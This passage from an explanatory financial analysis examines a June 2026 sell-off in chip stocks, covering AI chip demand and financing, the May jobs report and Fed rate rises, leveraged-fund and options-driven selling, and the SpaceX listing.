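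Much less than $90 billion was for AI. Alphabet intended to use the $40 billion program mainly to change how it pays the taxes due when employees receive shares, and did not expect to begin those sales until the third quarter. The other three parts totaled about $50 billion in their final form. Morningstar's *Alphabet raises $80 billion for AI efforts* started from the original plan, treated $30 billion of the gradual program as administrative, and also arrived at $50 billion as the number that mattered to investors. Even so, Davis Polk's *Alphabet $90 Billion Equity and Equity-Linked Offerings* says the public offerings were together the largest sale of new stock by an already listed American company.

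This was good news for chipmakers in the short run. Alphabet said that demand for its AI services exceeded what it could supply, as Stocktwits' *Alphabet Announces $80B Fund Raise, Berkshire Hathaway To Invest $10B* reported, and it was raising money partly to buy more equipment. Investors were willing to provide more than it first sought. But if a company sells shares to pay for its data centers and its share price falls, it must give up a larger stake to raise the same sum, and it may decide to build less. Friday's press report that Meta might also sell shares suggested that other companies would follow Alphabet.

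Some of Broadcom's other customers depended much more on outside money. OpenAI and Anthropic had nothing like Google's profits, and Broadcom was working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing for them by the end of 2028. The first financing, $35 billion for 1 gigawatt for Anthropic, closed in June, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. At that rate, 20 gigawatts would take $700 billion. Orders that depend on such financing stay strong only as long as lenders are willing to provide it, which is a stronger reason for doubt than the $1.2 billion missing from the third-quarter forecast.

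### What the later results showed

Broadcom's next quarterly results were a direct test of the fear that AI chip demand was weak. On September 2, Broadcom (2026) reported third-quarter AI chip revenue of $16.7 billion, $700 million more than it had forecast in June. This was above Visible Alpha's consensus but below Bloomberg's $17.2 billion. AI was the only part of the business that beat Broadcom's June forecasts, as software and non-AI chips both fell short.

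| Fiscal period | AI chip revenue, as of June | AI chip revenue, as of September |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.0 billion (forecast) | $16.7 billion (actual) |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | $20.8 billion (implied) | $21.7 billion (forecast) |
| Full year 2026 | $56 billion (forecast) | $58 billion (forecast) |
| Full year 2027 | More than $100 billion (forecast) | About $115 billion (forecast) |
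| Full year 2028 | Further growth, no figure | $230 billion (forecast) |

Tan gave the higher 2027 forecast that investors had wanted in June and said that demand exceeded even that. According to CRN, the limits on sales were Broadcom's ability to secure enough supply and its customers' ability to find memory and finish their data centers in time to install the chips. The bears of early June were wrong about Broadcom's sales in the summer of 2026, and if these forecasts hold, they were wrong about 2027 as well.

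The September figures do less to ease concerns about how customers will fund their purchases. Tan expected Anthropic to become the largest buyer of Broadcom's custom chips in 2027, with OpenAI second, so more of Broadcom's growth would come from customers that rely on outside funding. Forecasts for 2028 assume that this funding will still be available.

Broadcom's shares traded at about $360 that evening, down about 1%, even though the company had beaten its forecast and raised its outlook. The analysts' targets imply a price of about $479 before the June report, and two days of losses would have left it near $386 on June 5. The shares were therefore about 7% lower than at the end of the rout three months earlier. Investors evidently cared about more than the next few quarters of AI chip sales.

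Other chipmakers' results fit the same pattern. Micron's earnings per share rose thirteenfold in the quarter that ended in May, a sign of how strong the memory market was just before the rout, but those results could not reflect any later weakness. In November, chip shares led another sell-off despite strong earnings from Nvidia, according to Charles Schwab's *November Nightmare on Wall Street*.

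## The jobs report and the fear of higher interest rates

The new information on Friday, June 5, was the Labor Department's 8:30 a.m. report that American employers had added 172,000 jobs in May, about twice as many as economists expected. Traders concluded that the Federal Reserve would probably raise interest rates before the end of the year, which it did in September. Higher rates tend to lower share prices, but interest rates moved so little on June 5 that they can't by themselves explain a 10.3% fall in the chip index.

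### What the May report showed

Forecasts for May ranged from 80,000 new jobs, the figure Axios (2026) used, to Briefing.com's 96,000. Economists in a Reuters poll expected 85,000, as the Miami Herald reported. The Labor Department also raised its count for March from 185,000 to 214,000 and for April from 115,000 to 179,000, adding 93,000 jobs in total. After these revisions, employers had added an average of 188,000 jobs a month since the start of March, compared with about 10,000 a month in 2025.

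The law gives the Fed two goals, stable prices and maximum employment. Weak hiring had been a big reason for expecting rate cuts in 2026, even with inflation above the Fed's 2% target. After three solid months of hiring, that reason was largely gone, and the Fed could give more attention to inflation.

Other parts of the report were less impressive. Government employers accounted for 52,000 of the 172,000 jobs. The unemployment rate stayed at 4.3% for a third month. The share of unemployed people who had been out of work for 27 weeks or more rose from 25.3% to 27.5%, according to Briefing.com's *Bond Market Update* (2026). Average hourly pay rose 3.4% from a year earlier, down from 3.6% in April. If employers had been competing hard for workers, pay growth would more likely have sped up.

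### How traders' bets became odds of a rate rise

Newspapers usually take the odds of a rate rise from FedWatch, a tool run by the futures exchange company CME Group. It calculates them from the prices of futures contracts on the federal funds rate. Each contract covers one month, and its final price is 100 minus the average rate for that month. A price of 96.20 therefore implies an average rate of 3.80%.

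Suppose that the rate is now 3.63% and that the contract for the month after the next Fed meeting trades at 96.20. The price implies a rate 0.17 percentage points higher than today's. FedWatch assumes that the Fed moves in steps of a quarter point. If the only possible outcomes are no change and one rise, the odds of a rise are:

0.17 / 0.25 = 68%

To estimate the odds for a date several meetings away, the tool repeats this for each meeting and combines the results. The odds of a rise by year-end are the sum of the probabilities of all outcomes in which the Fed's target range ends the year above its current level.

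On June 5 those odds rose from 50.5% to 72.7%. Axios had reported them at 67% earlier in the day, up from 45% the week before. *Stronger Than Expected May Jobs, Rate Hike Projected by Year End*, from the market news service MNI, reported that traders now expected the first rate increase in December 2026 instead of March 2027.

The odds of a rate rise increased sharply, but the rate traders expected at year-end rose only slightly. If traders were considering only no rise or one quarter-point rise, the extra 22.2 percentage points of probability added 0.222 × 0.25, or less than 0.06 percentage points, to that expected rate.

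FedWatch odds are also an imperfect measure of what people believe. Some investors pay extra for contracts that protect them against rising rates, which makes a rise look more likely than they believe it is. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for June 16–17, the median respondent to a Fed survey of market participants still expected no change through early 2027 and then a cut. The manager of the Fed's market operations told the meeting that market prices implied one rise by mid-2027, later than traders had expected even before the jobs report. In the meantime, news of a preliminary peace agreement between the United States and Iran had lowered oil prices. That may explain the shift, but MNI and the Fed may also have measured expectations differently.

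### The move in Treasury yields

A Treasury yield is the annual return on US government debt, and it rises when the debt's price falls. The two-year yield rose 11 basis points (0.11 percentage points) to 4.16%, its highest close since February 2025. The ten-year yield, which matters more for mortgages and share prices, rose 5.5 basis points to 4.532%, as Ma reported.

The jobs report was almost certainly the cause. Investors sold Treasuries heavily as soon as it came out, and yields rose even though oil prices fell that day, which would normally have eased worries about inflation. As one would expect when American interest rates rise, the dollar gained 0.7% against a basket of other currencies, and gold, which pays no interest, fell 3.1%.

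### Why higher rates lower share prices

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, and money that arrives later is worth less today because an investor could earn a return on money received now. If investors require a return of 8% a year, $100 due in one year is worth $92.59 today, and $100 due in 20 years is worth $21.45. If they require 9%, the first value falls by 0.9% and the second by 16.8%. Higher rates therefore reduce share values most for companies whose profits lie mostly in the distant future, and investors in the AI trade believed many chipmakers were such companies.

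A standard formula puts this into one line. Suppose a company will pay its shareholders D next year, the payment will grow at a rate g every year forever, and investors require a return of r. The value today of all those payments is:

price = D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + … = D / (r − g)

The formula works only if r is greater than g. The smaller the gap between them, the higher the price and the more it falls when r rises.

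With a gap of 3%, a share costs 33.3 times next year's payment. If r rises by as much as the ten-year yield did on June 5, the gap becomes 3.055%, and the price falls by about 1.8%:

3 / 3.055 = 0.982

The same rise in r would cause a 10.3% fall only if the gap started at about 0.5%, which means the share would cost about 200 times next year's payment. Chip shares were expensive, but less so than that. Marvell, for example, had traded at 61.7 times its expected earnings. If it had paid out all those earnings, the formula would give a fall of about 3%, but Marvell's shares fell about 17%.

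Even 1.8% is probably too high, because the formula raises r by the same amount for every future year. On June 5, yields rose most on short-term debt and hardly at all on 30-year bonds. The last column below shows roughly how much value a single payment due at each date lost, assuming investors' required return rose only as much as the Treasury yield for that date.

| Maturity | Rise in yield | Yield at close | Fall in today's value of a payment due then |
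|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 11 basis points | 4.16% | 0.2% |
| 3 years | 11 basis points | 4.21% | 0.3% |
| 5 years | 9 basis points | 4.28% | 0.4% |
| 10 years | 6 basis points | 4.54% | 0.6% |
| 30 years | 2 basis points | 5.00% | 0.6% |

A payment due in 30 years is discounted for three times as long as one due in ten, but the 30-year yield rose only a third as much as the 10-year yield, so both payments lost about the same share of their value. Payments due between those dates may have lost slightly more. By this calculation, the rise in Treasury yields would have lowered share prices by less than 1%, however far in the future a company's profits were.

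### What the calculation leaves out

The return that investors require from a share has two parts, the yield on safe government debt and an extra return for taking risk. The calculation changes only the yield, so prices would fall further if the extra return also rose on June 5. With a gap of 3%, r would have to rise by about 34 basis points to produce a 10.3% fall, and the rise in government bond yields accounted for only 5.5 of those. Greater caution about risk or lower growth expectations would have to account for the rest.

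Investors were accepting very little extra return for the risk of owning stocks that summer. At 27.9 times expected earnings, the S&P 500 offered about $3.60 of profit a year for every $100 invested, while a ten-year Treasury paid about $4.50 with far less risk. Shareholders were counting on growth to make up the difference. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for July 28–29 describe a related measure, which compares companies' expected earnings with share prices and adjusts for long-term interest rates. In recent history it had been lower only during the dot-com bubble around 2000. With so little extra return, a modest rise in rates could have made some investors reconsider how much risk they wanted, which would have a much larger effect than the rise itself. This is a plausible explanation for part of the fall, but no one can directly observe the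 extra return investors require.

The path of short-term rates also matters, because a first rise is often followed by others. On June 5, James Egelhof, chief US economist at BNP Paribas, forecast a series of rises starting in December. Bond yields already reflect what investors expect on average, but there can still be a small chance of much steeper rises. Those can cause a recession, which would reduce both profits and the price investors pay for them.

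Higher rates also make borrowing more expensive for chip buyers that rely on outside money. Borrowing $35 billion, the size of the June financing for Anthropic's chips, would cost about $39 million more a year if rates were 11 basis points higher, which is trivial for such a project. A full percentage point would add $350 million a year, and lenders worried about the economy might refuse to lend at all.

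Good economic news can also raise share prices, because companies sell more when more people have jobs, which raises D and g in the formula. Trump made a version of this argument on June 5, complaining that stocks should rise on a great jobs report and that "Growth does not mean inflation!" But a chipmaker that sells mainly to data centers gains little from extra hiring at restaurants or in local government, so it gets less benefit to offset the higher rates.

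### Bonds moved before most of the stock losses

By the time the stock market opened, the two-year yield had risen 10 of its eventual 11 basis points. The Nasdaq composite was down 1.2% at the open, according to the Miami Herald, and lost about three more percentage points by the close. Over the same hours, short-term yields changed little, and the 30-year bond recovered about half of its morning loss.

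The jobs report can easily account for the weak opening, but it's a poor explanation for the continued fall in chip shares that afternoon. Some shareholders may have reacted slowly, but traders in stock index futures usually respond to a jobs report within minutes. If the fear of higher rates had kept growing through the day, bond investors should have kept selling too, at least the short-term debt most sensitive to the Fed.

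Later events also suggest that higher rates alone did not cause the S&P 500's 2.64% fall on June 5. Between the Fed's June and July meetings, Treasury yields rose 25 to 30 basis points, about five times the ten-year yield's rise of 5.5 basis points on June 5. The S&P 500 ended that period only slightly lower, according to the Federal Reserve. The comparison is not exact, because investors had six weeks to absorb that rise instead of a day, and strong profits helped support prices. Still, it's hard to argue that the much smaller rise on June 5 was enough to cause that day's fall.

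Fear of higher interest rates is a better explanation for the small companies whose shares fell on Friday. The Fed's staff reported in June that credit was still somewhat tight for many small businesses while large ones could borrow easily.

### Doubts about the jobs figures

Several economists warned against reading too much into the May report. Christopher Hodge, chief US economist at Natixis CIB Americas, called it a "goldilocks labor market", strong enough that the Fed did not need to cut rates but not so strong that it was adding to inflation. Hodge pointed to slow pay growth, high productivity and stable inflation expectations, and thought the Fed would need much more before raising rates.

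Bank of America attributed part of the gain to early hiring for the soccer World Cup, which the United States co-hosted that summer. MNI thought that good weather and the Labor Department's seasonal adjustment might have inflated the total, though it still found the broader trend impressively strong. Leisure and hospitality employment then fell by 61,000 in June because seasonal hiring was weaker than usual, according to Fox Business' *US economy added jobs at a slower pace than expected in June* (2026). This gives the World Cup explanation some support, since businesses that had already hired in May would have had fewer jobs left to fill in June.

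The Labor Department revises its first estimate of each month's job growth twice, because many employers answer its survey late. In early July it cut May's gain from 172,000 to 129,000. On August 7 it cut the figure again, to 63,000, as Fox Business' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in July* (2026) reported.

| Month of 2026 | First estimate | Estimate on August 7 |
|---|---|---|
| May | 172,000 | 63,000 |
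| June | 57,000 | 20,000 |
| July | −23,000 | −23,000 |

The Labor Department's final figure for May, 63,000 jobs, was lower than all the forecasts that its first figure had beaten. If the department had published 63,000 on June 5, newspapers would have reported a disappointing month, and the odds of a rate rise would more likely have fallen. By August, job growth over the latest three months averaged 20,000 a month, compared with the three-month average of 188,000 that investors saw on June 5.

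These revisions show how little one month's jobs estimate can establish, since a revision of 109,000 is larger than the original gap between the report and the forecasts. Investors may still have acted rationally in June, because they could only act on the figures they had.

### Why the Fed raised rates anyway

The Fed could tolerate weak hiring because unemployment wasn't rising. The jobless rate fell to 4.1% in July even as employers cut 23,000 jobs, because 264,000 people left the labor force. Wiseman (2026), in *The economy has been weaker than we thought*, explained that the country now needed far fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady. Employers had needed to add about 155,000 a month in 2023 and 2024. A Federal Reserve study put the new figure at perhaps close to zero, because immigration had fallen sharply and many older workers were retiring. A gain of 63,000 jobs, which would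 have looked weak two years earlier, was now enough to keep unemployment steady.

Inflation also stayed high. Five days after the rout, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index Summary* (2026) showed that consumer prices had risen 4.2% in the year to May, up from 3.8% in the year to April. Energy was the main reason, with prices up 23.5% over the year and gasoline up 40.5%. Prices excluding food and energy had risen 2.9%.

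The Fed sets its 2% target using a different measure, the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) index. It also watches the core version, which leaves out food and energy because their prices swing widely.

| 12 months ending | PCE inflation | Core PCE inflation |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| May 2026 | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| June 2026 (Fed staff estimate) | 3.7% | 3.3% |
| July 2026 | 3.7% | 3.3% |
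| October 2026 | 3.8% | 3.3% |

Total inflation eased in the summer when energy prices dropped, then rose again when they rebounded. Core inflation barely changed. It was already 3% just before the Iran war, according to Associated Press' *Federal Reserve hikes key rate for 1st time in 3 years* (2026), so high energy prices were not the only cause of high inflation.

Many Fed officials said in June that the labor market was not adding to inflation. They blamed tariffs, the war, and spending on AI, which had raised the prices of technology products and electricity. Most of them described a scenario in which these pressures persisted while the job market stayed stable, and almost all of that group thought higher rates would then be appropriate. Hodge was right that employment was not fueling inflation, but their case for higher rates required only that the job market stay stable.

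Heavy spending on chips also makes it harder to separate worries about AI from worries about interest rates. The spending raised chipmakers' sales, but it also helped push up prices, which gave the Fed a reason to tighten. In July several officials thought the AI boom had so far affected only a few kinds of consumer prices, while several others believed it was already raising prices more broadly.

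### From the June hold to the September rise

Kevin Warsh's first meeting as Fed chair ended on June 17 with no change in rates. Nine of the 18 officials who submitted projections expected at least one rise in 2026, and six of those nine expected two or more. Eight expected no change and one expected a cut (Rugaber, 2026, *Federal Reserve keeps rate unchanged*). In March no official had projected a rise.

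The median interest-rate projection for the end of 2026 rose from 3.4% to 3.8%, according to the bond investment firm PIMCO. The new median is the midpoint between the ninth-lowest of the 18 projections, which assumed no change in rates, and the tenth-lowest, which assumed one increase. Warsh, who had argued for lower rates while seeking the job, did not submit a projection.

| Meeting ended | Decision | Vote | Target range afterward |
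|---|---|---|---|
| June 17 | No change | 12–0 | 3.50%–3.75% |
| July 29 | No change | 9–3 | 3.50%–3.75% |
| September 16 | Quarter-point rise | 12–0 | 3.75%–4.00% |
| October 28 | No change | 10–2 | 3.75%–4.00% |

The three dissenters in July, Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan, wanted to raise interest rates immediately (Federal Reserve, 2026). Warsh gave little explanation for waiting, and investors pushed long-term rates higher. They demand higher yields when they think a central bank will tolerate inflation, because inflation reduces the buying power of the money they are repaid. By the week of the September meeting, the ten-year yield had reached 5% for the first time in three years.

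The weak jobs report of August 7 briefly lowered the FedWatch odds of a September rate rise, from 55% to 44.1% in a day. In a speech in late August, Warsh warned that the Fed would have work to do unless inflation was clearly heading back to 2%, and a September report showed that prices were still rising quickly. Diane Swonk, chief economist at the accounting firm KPMG, argued that raising the Fed's short-term rate might lower long-term rates by restoring confidence in the 2% target.

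On September 16 the Fed raised rates for the first time since July 2023. Warsh said the summer's figures did not show that the underlying trend had meaningfully improved. Irwin (2026), in *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era*, noted that the decision put Warsh at risk of a clash with Trump, who wanted lower rates and had threatened to cut off trade with many countries if the Fed did not deliver them.

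Traders were therefore right on June 5 to fear a rate rise, which came about three months earlier than the December date they had thought most likely. The market also predicted this better than many professional forecasters. In the Fed's July survey, the median respondent still expected no change in rates in 2026 or 2027, while futures prices implied a rise by September.

In October the Fed left interest rates unchanged while it waited for more information. Irwin (2026) reported in *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents* that Hammack and Cook dissented in favor of another rise, and that FedWatch put the odds of one in December at 86%. According to Trading Economics' *Treasury Yields Jump After Jobs Report* (2026), the ten-year yield had fallen to about 4.85% by November 6, as investors who were worried about falling share prices bought government bonds.

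The jobs report of December 4 also surprised economists, this time by being weak. They had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs in November, but employers cut 6,000. Traders still expected the Fed to raise its target range to 4.00%–4.25% at its meeting of December 8–9, according to Reuters' *Fed rate hike seen next week, with two on tap in 2027* (2026). Markets put the chance of that quarter-point rise at 94.6% and the chance of a half-point rise at 5.4%, according to EconoTimes' *Markets Price 94.6% Chance of a 25-Basis-Point Fed Hike Dec. 9* (2026). The weak report did lead traders to expect two more rises in 2027 instead of three.

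## Crowded positions and forced selling

Chip shares kept falling on June 5 for hours after short-term bond yields had nearly finished moving, and there was little fresh news about chip demand. Crowding could explain this. When many investors hold the same shares, some of them with borrowed money, a price drop forces some of them to sell, which lowers the price further. Records of holdings and options trading leave little doubt that chip shares were crowded by June, but there are only estimates of how much forced selling took place that day.

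### How selling leads to more selling

Some of the selling in a rout is voluntary. An investor whose Micron shares have tripled may take the profit at the first sign of trouble. Other traders leave stop-loss orders, which instruct their brokers to sell once a share drops to a set price. If many traders choose similar prices, one batch of orders can push the share price down far enough to trigger the next.

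Investors who borrow to buy shares may be forced to sell when prices fall. Suppose an investor puts up $100, borrows $200 and buys $300 of chip shares, and the lender requires the investor's own money to be at least a third of the total. After a 10.3% fall, the shares are worth $269 and the investor's own money is down to $69, about a quarter of the total. The lender then demands more collateral, known as a margin call. An investor without spare cash must sell about $62 of shares to get back to a third.

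Volatility-controlled funds sell because prices have started to swing more, whichever way they go next. A simple version of their rule is:

share of the fund in stocks = target volatility / measured volatility

Volatility here means the typical size of daily price moves, converted to a yearly rate. The S&P 500 had been very calm, with volatility of 10.15% over the previous 21 trading days, according to a Goldman Sachs note reprinted in *Under overfladen på fredagens styrtdyk* (Langer, 2026). A one-day fall of 2.64% would raise that figure to about 13.5%. A fund targeting 10% volatility by this measure would then have to cut its stock holdings from 99% of its assets to 74%.

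Barclays estimated that such funds might cut their US stock allocation by about 14 percentage points after Friday's rout, according to Newsquawk's *Commentary on the recent AI-related sell-off and near-term points to watch*. That would have been their largest one-day reduction since February 6. Because the estimate was a forecast of later sales, it is more relevant to the following week than to June 5.

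Options dealers can also add to a fall. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a set price, and a put option gives the right to sell at a set price. Dealers who sell options protect themselves by trading the shares. A dealer who has sold a call on 100 shares might hold 60 of them as a hedge. If the share price falls, the owner is less likely to use the call, so the dealer may need only 40 and sell the other 20. A dealer who has sold a put faces a growing loss as the price falls and sells shares to offset it. Traders call this position negative gamma. A dealer in it sells as prices fall and buys as they rise.

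### How crowded chip shares were

The best figures on hedge funds come from Goldman Sachs' prime brokerage, which lends to the funds and handles their trades, so it can count its clients' positions directly. Chip companies and their equipment suppliers made up about 10% of those clients' net stock holdings in January and a record of about 24% in June, according to Goldman Sachs' *At the Half* (2026). Goldman did not say when in June the record came, and it may have come after the rout, since chip shares ended the month above their June 3 peak.

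Much of that increase required no buying. If a fund had 10% of its money in the chip index in January and its other holdings stayed flat, the rally to June 3 alone would have lifted the chip share to about 18%. Hedge funds were in fact selling. In the month before May 22, their net sales of chip stocks were larger than those of any other American industry group, according to Goldman Sachs' *How Hedge Funds Are Trading Semiconductor Stocks* (2026). Prices rose faster than the funds sold, and the funds' overall exposure to AI shares stayed near a record, as Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported.

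An earlier Goldman study of 1,059 hedge funds found that they had added to their technology holdings before most of the rally. By the start of the second quarter, their tilt toward the sector had risen 8.53 percentage points, the largest quarterly increase on record, according to The Tribune's *Hedge funds double down on AI stocks* (2026). Chipmakers also made up a record share of their portfolios, while software's share was the lowest since 2019, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Hedge Funds Push Semiconductor Weight to a Record High, Goldman Says*.

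Hedge funds were also using a great deal of borrowed money. Their gross leverage, the total of their bets on rising and falling prices relative to their own capital, was at a record in May. Net leverage, which subtracts the bets on falling prices from those on rising prices, had barely changed. Funds had made their largest bets against broad share indexes in 10 years, mainly to protect themselves. Those bets gained value on June 5 and would have reduced the pressure to sell. Vincent Lin, who co-heads the Goldman team, saw restraint rather than euphoria among hedge funds in May.

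Small investors showed less restraint. Investors traded 70.8 million options contracts a day in May, 30.4% more than a year earlier, according to SIFMA's *Monthly Market Metrics and Trends* (2026). Just before the fall, demand for calls on individual shares, relative to puts, was the highest outside the late-1990s technology bubble and the "meme stock" craze of 2021, according to Mandy Xu of Cboe, which runs options exchanges, in *Single Stock Volatility Jumps to a Record vs. the VIX® Index* (2026). Almost two-thirds of small investors' new options trades in the largest technology companies were bets on higher prices.

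Investors were still adding to chip funds after Broadcom's report. On June 4, the iShares Semiconductor ETF, an unleveraged exchange-traded fund, took in $646 million, and a memory-chip fund took in $495 million, or 2.85% of its assets, according to *Daily ETF Flows* (2026). These purchases fit what the trader Dennis Dick described to Reuters as "blindly buying the dip", and they left more people with losses the next day.

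When the chip index peaked on June 3, it was 60% to 90% above its average for the previous 200 trading days by a rough calculation, which is extremely stretched by this common measure. The estimate assumes that the index climbed steadily from about 7,500 points at the end of March to just under 14,000, and that it averaged between 6,500 and 8,000 points in the earlier part of the period. Ohsung Kwon of Wells Fargo used the word "overbought", which refers to rises like this, when he told Reuters that positioning had driven the fall more than fundamentals. But the size of the rise doesn't show who owned the shares or whether anyone had to sell.

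The strategist Mark Hackett made a stronger claim, that investors' chip positions far exceeded their long-term allocation. Andriyanto's *Nasdaq Sinks 4% as Chip Stock Selloff Hits Wall Street* took the remark from the Indonesian outlet Katadata and gave no figures for it. Goldman's data are consistent with the claim. Hedge funds' allocation had dropped from 24% to about 19% by late July, but it was still higher than in 95% of the previous five years. However, five years is a short period for judging a long-term norm, especially when it includes most of the AI boom, and hedge funds are only one group of investors.

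### What leveraged funds had to sell

Like a borrower facing a margin call, a leveraged fund is forced to trade. It promises a multiple of the daily move in an index or share, so it must adjust its position every day to keep its exposure at that multiple of its assets. It gets this exposure partly by owning shares and partly through contracts with banks, which hedge by trading the shares.

Call the fund's assets A, its multiple L and the day's return r, and suppose that investors neither add nor withdraw money. The fund begins the day with exposure of A × L. By the close:

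assets = A × (1 + L × r)

exposure the fund has = A × L × (1 + r)

exposure the fund needs = A × L × (1 + L × r)

trade at the close = need − have = A × L × (L − 1) × r

On a day when prices fall, r is negative and the fund sells. As an illustration, a three-times fund with $10 billion must sell about $6.2 billion of exposure after a 10.3% fall:

10 × 3 × 2 × 0.103 = 6.18

Inverse funds, which rise when the index falls, also have to sell after a fall. Their multiple is negative, so L × (L − 1) is still positive, and it is larger than for an ordinary fund with the same degree of leverage.

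| Multiple | L × (L − 1) | Sale per $1 billion of assets after a 10.3% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | $206 million |
| 3 | 6 | $618 million |
| −1 | 2 | $206 million |
| −2 | 6 | $618 million |
| −3 | 12 | $1.24 billion |

Leveraged funds behaved as designed on June 5. A fund promising twice Micron's daily move fell 26.65% (Williams, 2026, *The 2x Micron ETF (MUU) Shed 26.65% in One Day*), twice Micron's loss. A two-times fund covering the whole chip industry fell about 17% (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *USD Implodes 17% And June 8th Could Be Worse*). Its loss was less than twice the PHLX chip index's 10.3% fall because it follows a different index.

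In a May 28 note, Nomura strategist Charlie McElligott counted about $187 billion in leveraged funds, including $39.0 billion in chip funds. After a 10.3% fall, the chip funds would have had to sell $8 billion if they all used twofold leverage, or $24 billion if they all used threefold leverage.

Another Nomura figure helps to narrow that range. Leveraged funds of all kinds had to trade about $9 billion for every 1% move in the market, according to Marcus Today's *The hidden danger of leveraged ETFs*, published in late June. On $187 billion of assets, this implies an average L × (L − 1) of about 4.8. Applying the same average to the chip funds gives:

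39.0 × 4.8 × 0.103 = $19 billion

If the funds' indexes fell only 8.4%, as the index behind the 17% loss did, their estimated sales come to about $16 billion. Chip funds probably sold roughly $15 billion to $20 billion of exposure that day, though this estimate is based on their assets, not on trading records. Leveraged Nasdaq-100 funds also had to sell chip shares.

When the S&P 500 fell 2.7% on October 10, 2025, JPMorgan blamed leveraged funds for the speed of the decline and estimated that they had sold about $26 billion of shares into the close, according to The Wealth Advisor's *JPMorgan Blames Pace Of Friday's Stock Selloff On Levered ETFs*. On June 5, the S&P 500 fell almost as far, and technology shares fell further.

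These funds do most of their rebalancing near the close, and the chip index was already down almost 8.5% earlier in the afternoon, so their closing trades could have directly caused at most about the last two percentage points of the fall. But anyone who knows the formula can predict those trades, and fast traders may sell ahead of them. McElligott had warned of such a chain a week before the fall, which makes the explanation more credible than if analysts had thought of it only afterward.

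Investors in leveraged funds can offset part of the forced selling by adding money after a fall. The largest three-times chip fund had a record $2.3 billion of withdrawals in late May, then took in $1.09 billion on June 10, according to *Direxion 3X Semiconductor Bull ETF Flips From $2.3B Outflow to $1.09B Inflow*. A three-times fund buys $3 of exposure with each new dollar, so the June 10 inflow would have produced about $3.3 billion of buying. AMRO, an international organization that monitors East Asian economies, says that for this reason the evidence on whether leveraged funds make markets more volatile is mixed. It considers funds that follow a single share more dangerous than those that follow a broad index, because all their trades are in one company's shares.

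South Korea introduced such funds on May 27, when 14 leveraged funds that tracked either Samsung Electronics or SK Hynix began trading in Seoul. On their busiest days they accounted for around 40% of the trading in Kospi shares, though their combined assets were less than 1% of the two companies' market value. An older two-times SK Hynix fund had reached $16 billion by late June, according to Funds Society. At that size, it would have had to sell about $3.2 billion of exposure after SK Hynix's 9.92% fall on June 5. Forced selling may therefore explain why modest news from New York led to such a large drop in Seoul that morning.

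### What options trading showed on June 5

Trading in options on the S&P 500 and on the main Nasdaq-100 fund set records that Friday. *Downside Risks Rise as Tech Volatility Spikes* (Xu, 2026) reports that investors traded 7.78 million S&P 500 contracts, 64% of which expired the same day. Puts made up 27% of small investors' new options trades in the largest technology companies, up from 15% a week earlier. These exchange counts show a sudden rush for protection, but not how many shares dealers sold as a result.

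The data company SpotGamma estimated in *The AI Trade Unwinds* (2026) that hedging of the day's options trades in S&P 500 companies created pressure equal to about $8 billion of stock sales, the largest reading in 30 days. Much of it came from investors selling calls, after earlier call buying had helped push chip shares up. SpotGamma has to infer what dealers hold, and its estimate covers all S&P 500 companies, not just chipmakers.

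SpotGamma also found that a large chip fund closed near the price where dealers' hedging would most amplify further moves. The fund had begun the day in a range where hedging tended to steady the price. Dealers' sales therefore explain the later part of the decline better than its beginning.

Xu called the fall mostly a "positioning-driven unwind" in one sector. Option prices supported this, since they showed that investors still expected shares to move together much less than they usually do in a broad panic. Six of the S&P 500's 11 sectors had also risen over the week. But investors who had changed their minds only about AI would also have sold one sector and kept the rest, so the pattern can't show that anyone was forced to sell.

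Trading volume is another reason for caution. On June 5 it was only 13% above its recent average, a modest increase for the chip index's worst day in six years. Prices can also drop steeply without heavy selling if buyers step back. Michael Monaghan of Founder ETFs gave Roytburg this explanation for a sharp drop on June 9.

Hedge funds also spread out their selling. Between early June and August, their exposure to American technology shares fell about 10%, their fastest reduction on record, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash US technology exposure as AI trade unwind accelerates*.

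### Did SpaceX draw money out of chip shares?

SpaceX was due to go public on June 12 at a valuation of about $1.75 trillion, though investors needed cash only for the small part of the company on sale. Roytburg said it was set to be the largest initial public offering ever, a record Saudi Aramco had held since raising $29.4 billion in 2019. AP called Anthropic's $81 billion offering in November the largest ever, so the SpaceX sale, if it went as planned, raised between $29.4 billion and $81 billion.

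Several commentators thought investors had sold chip shares to buy into SpaceX's listing. Brian Jacobsen of Annex Wealth Management told Roytburg that SpaceX was one of the "shiny new toys" pulling money out of technology shares. Andriyanto stated as fact that investors had raised cash for the listing. The day before the rout, the financial blog ZeroHedge had suggested in a post that Langer reprinted that investors might sell chip shares to raise money. None of them gave figures for such sales.

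The idea is reasonable, since an investor who needs cash may well sell the holding that has gained most, but the sums look too small to explain much of the June 5 fall. Chip companies made up roughly 18% of the S&P 500. If buyers had raised as much as $81 billion by selling S&P 500 stocks in proportion to their size, they would have sold about $15 billion of chip shares, and they had weeks to do it. They could have sold more chip shares and less of everything else, but the offering didn't require them to sell on that Friday. The only fund-flow data from just before the fall show money entering chip funds, though they cover a single day and leave out investors who sold shares directly.

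Index funds might have needed far more cash than the offering raised. A fund that tracks an index must buy shares in any company that joins it, and usually sells some of its other shares to pay for them. Fundstrat's *Are The Infallible Tech Stocks Coming Back to Earth* (2026) argued on June 10 that investors were "probably" already raising cash because SpaceX would enter the Nasdaq-100 and the Russell 1000, an index of large American companies. But index funds normally trade when the index changes, which had not happened by June 5. The Straits Times also reported on June 5 that S&P had ruled out a quick entry to the S&P 500, so funds tracking that index, the most popular one, had no reason to sell shares to buy SpaceX.

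SpaceX and chip shares later fell together. SpaceX lost 16.4% on June 22, or about $400 billion of market value, and Samsung and SK Hynix each fell close to 12% in the next Korean session, according to TheStreet Pro's *Is SpaceX the Trap Door to a Global Tech Beatdown*. If investors had mainly been moving money between the two, chip shares should have benefited when SpaceX fell.

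## Whether analysts saw a correction or the end of the AI rally

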